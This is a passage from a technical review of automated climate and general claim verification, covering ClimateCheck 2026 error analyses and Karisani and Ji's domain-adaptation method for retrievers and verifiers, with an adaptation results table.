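Recall is less reliable, because relevant abstracts can be missing from the answer key. In 2025, annotators added abstracts that several competing systems had found, which favoured teams that entered early. In 2026, the system with the lowest recall returned five abstracts per claim, of which four on average were unlabelled. Abu Ahmad and colleagues scored the unlabelled abstracts automatically, and those from this system scored higher than those from any other team.

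The most common verification error in 2026 was treating weakly related evidence as support. ClimateSense did this for 27% of the pairs labelled "not enough information", and a system based on GPT-4o-mini did it for 48%. The GPT-4o-mini system also marked 39% of refuting abstracts as supporting, which could make misinformation appear to have scientific support.

Research abstracts are poor evidence for checking some claims. Systems refuted claims that climate impacts are harmless more often than claims that climate policies won't work or that climate science is unreliable. Abstracts can hardly settle the last kind of claim, because they summarize the research whose reliability is in question.

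In a related task from CheckThat!, a long-running fact-checking competition, entrants identify the study that a post refers to (*The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*, 2026). Posts in ClimateCheck, by contrast, need not mention any study. *SciClaimSeekers at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) uses a language model to rerank candidate papers, while *Claim2Source at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) builds verification into the reranking. The second approach could help with the ice post, where the paper that shares the most words with it does not address the claim.

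### Adapting both stages without new labels

ClimateCheck's winners trained their retrievers on labelled examples from the dataset. *Fact Checking Beyond Training Set* (Karisani and Ji, 2024) adapts a system using only unlabelled claims and documents from the new domain. The domains are topics, such as politics and business, within two collections of claims from fact-checking websites, so the experiment tests a change of subject rather than of document genre.

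Their retriever has one encoder for claims, $f_c$, and another for documents, $f_d$. It scores a pair by the dot product $f_c(C) \cdot f_d(D)$, and its training has four steps:

1. A language model writes artificial claims for documents in the new domain, and both encoders practise matching them.
2. The encoders train on labelled pairs from the old domain, $S$.
3. A copy of the claim encoder adapts to the new domain, $T$. A second network, $g$, tries to tell old claims from new ones by their vectors, while the copy learns to fool it.
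4. The document encoder goes through the same process.

In the third step, $g$ minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log g(f_c^S(C^S))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1-g(f_c^T(C^T))\big)\big]$$

where $g$ estimates the probability that a vector comes from the old domain. When $g$ can no longer tell them apart, claims on both topics occupy the same region of the vector space. Nothing in this step checks that a new claim stays close to its own evidence. Starting from a copy of the trained encoder makes that more likely.

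The verifier is trained on labelled examples from the old domain, with a penalty for any difference between the domains in the covariance of its vectors. Karisani and Ji also train it on each example in both orders, claim first and evidence first. They added the second order because GPT-3, shown an example in which "MIT is the alma mater of GHI" supported "GHI studied at MIT", failed on a similar pair in reverse.

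Finally, the system gives more weight to the documents the retriever ranked highest. It averages the verifier's scores for the first document, the first two, the first three and so on, then averages those averages. With three documents, the weights would be 61%, 28% and 11%.

The table gives the whole system's macro-F1, in per cent, for eight transfer tests. The first six use the MultiFC collection and the last two use claims from Snopes. "Supported" is the share of claims with that label in the old and new domains.

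| Trained on → tested on | Supported, old → new | Without adaptation | With adaptation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous → arts | 33 → 9 | 59.0 | 59.5 | 0.5 |
| Miscellaneous → business | 33 → 48 | 58.3 | 60.5 | 2.2 |
| Miscellaneous → sensitive subjects | 33 → 29 | 60.7 | 64.8 | 4.1 |
| Politics → arts | 33 → 9 | 61.0 | 61.5 | 0.5 |
| Politics → business | 33 → 48 | 57.3 | 60.3 | 3.0 |
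| Politics → sensitive subjects | 33 → 29 | 60.5 | 64.3 | 3.8 |
| General → news | 19 → 14 | 38.3 | 44.0 | 5.7 |
| News → general | 14 → 19 | 39.1 | 43.5 | 4.4 |

Adaptation helped in every test, by 3 points on average. Its average advantage over the best combinations of existing adaptation methods was only 1 to 2 points.

Most of the benefit came from adapting the verifier. In Karisani and Ji's two ablation tests, leaving out the retriever's adaptation lowered performance by 0.3 points each time, while leaving out the verifier's lowered it by 1.1 and 3.1 points. Even perfect retrieval would have added only 2 to 3 points on average, far less than the 14 to 22 points of accuracy that Usmanova and colleagues gained from gold evidence. One likely reason is that the MultiFC documents came from Google searches for the claims. Karisani and Ji found that the documents for one claim mostly agreed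 with each other, so missing one did little harm.

The gains were smallest where the share of supported claims differed most between the old and new data. The gain was half a point on arts, where the share fell from 33% to 9%, and about 4 to 6 points where the shares were within 5 percentage points of each other. This may be because, when far fewer of the new claims are supported, making the two sets of vectors look alike can push some unsupported claims into the region where the verifier classifies claims as supported. Eight overlapping tests can't establish the cause, but they are a reason to estimate the share of supported claims in the new data before adapting a detector this way.
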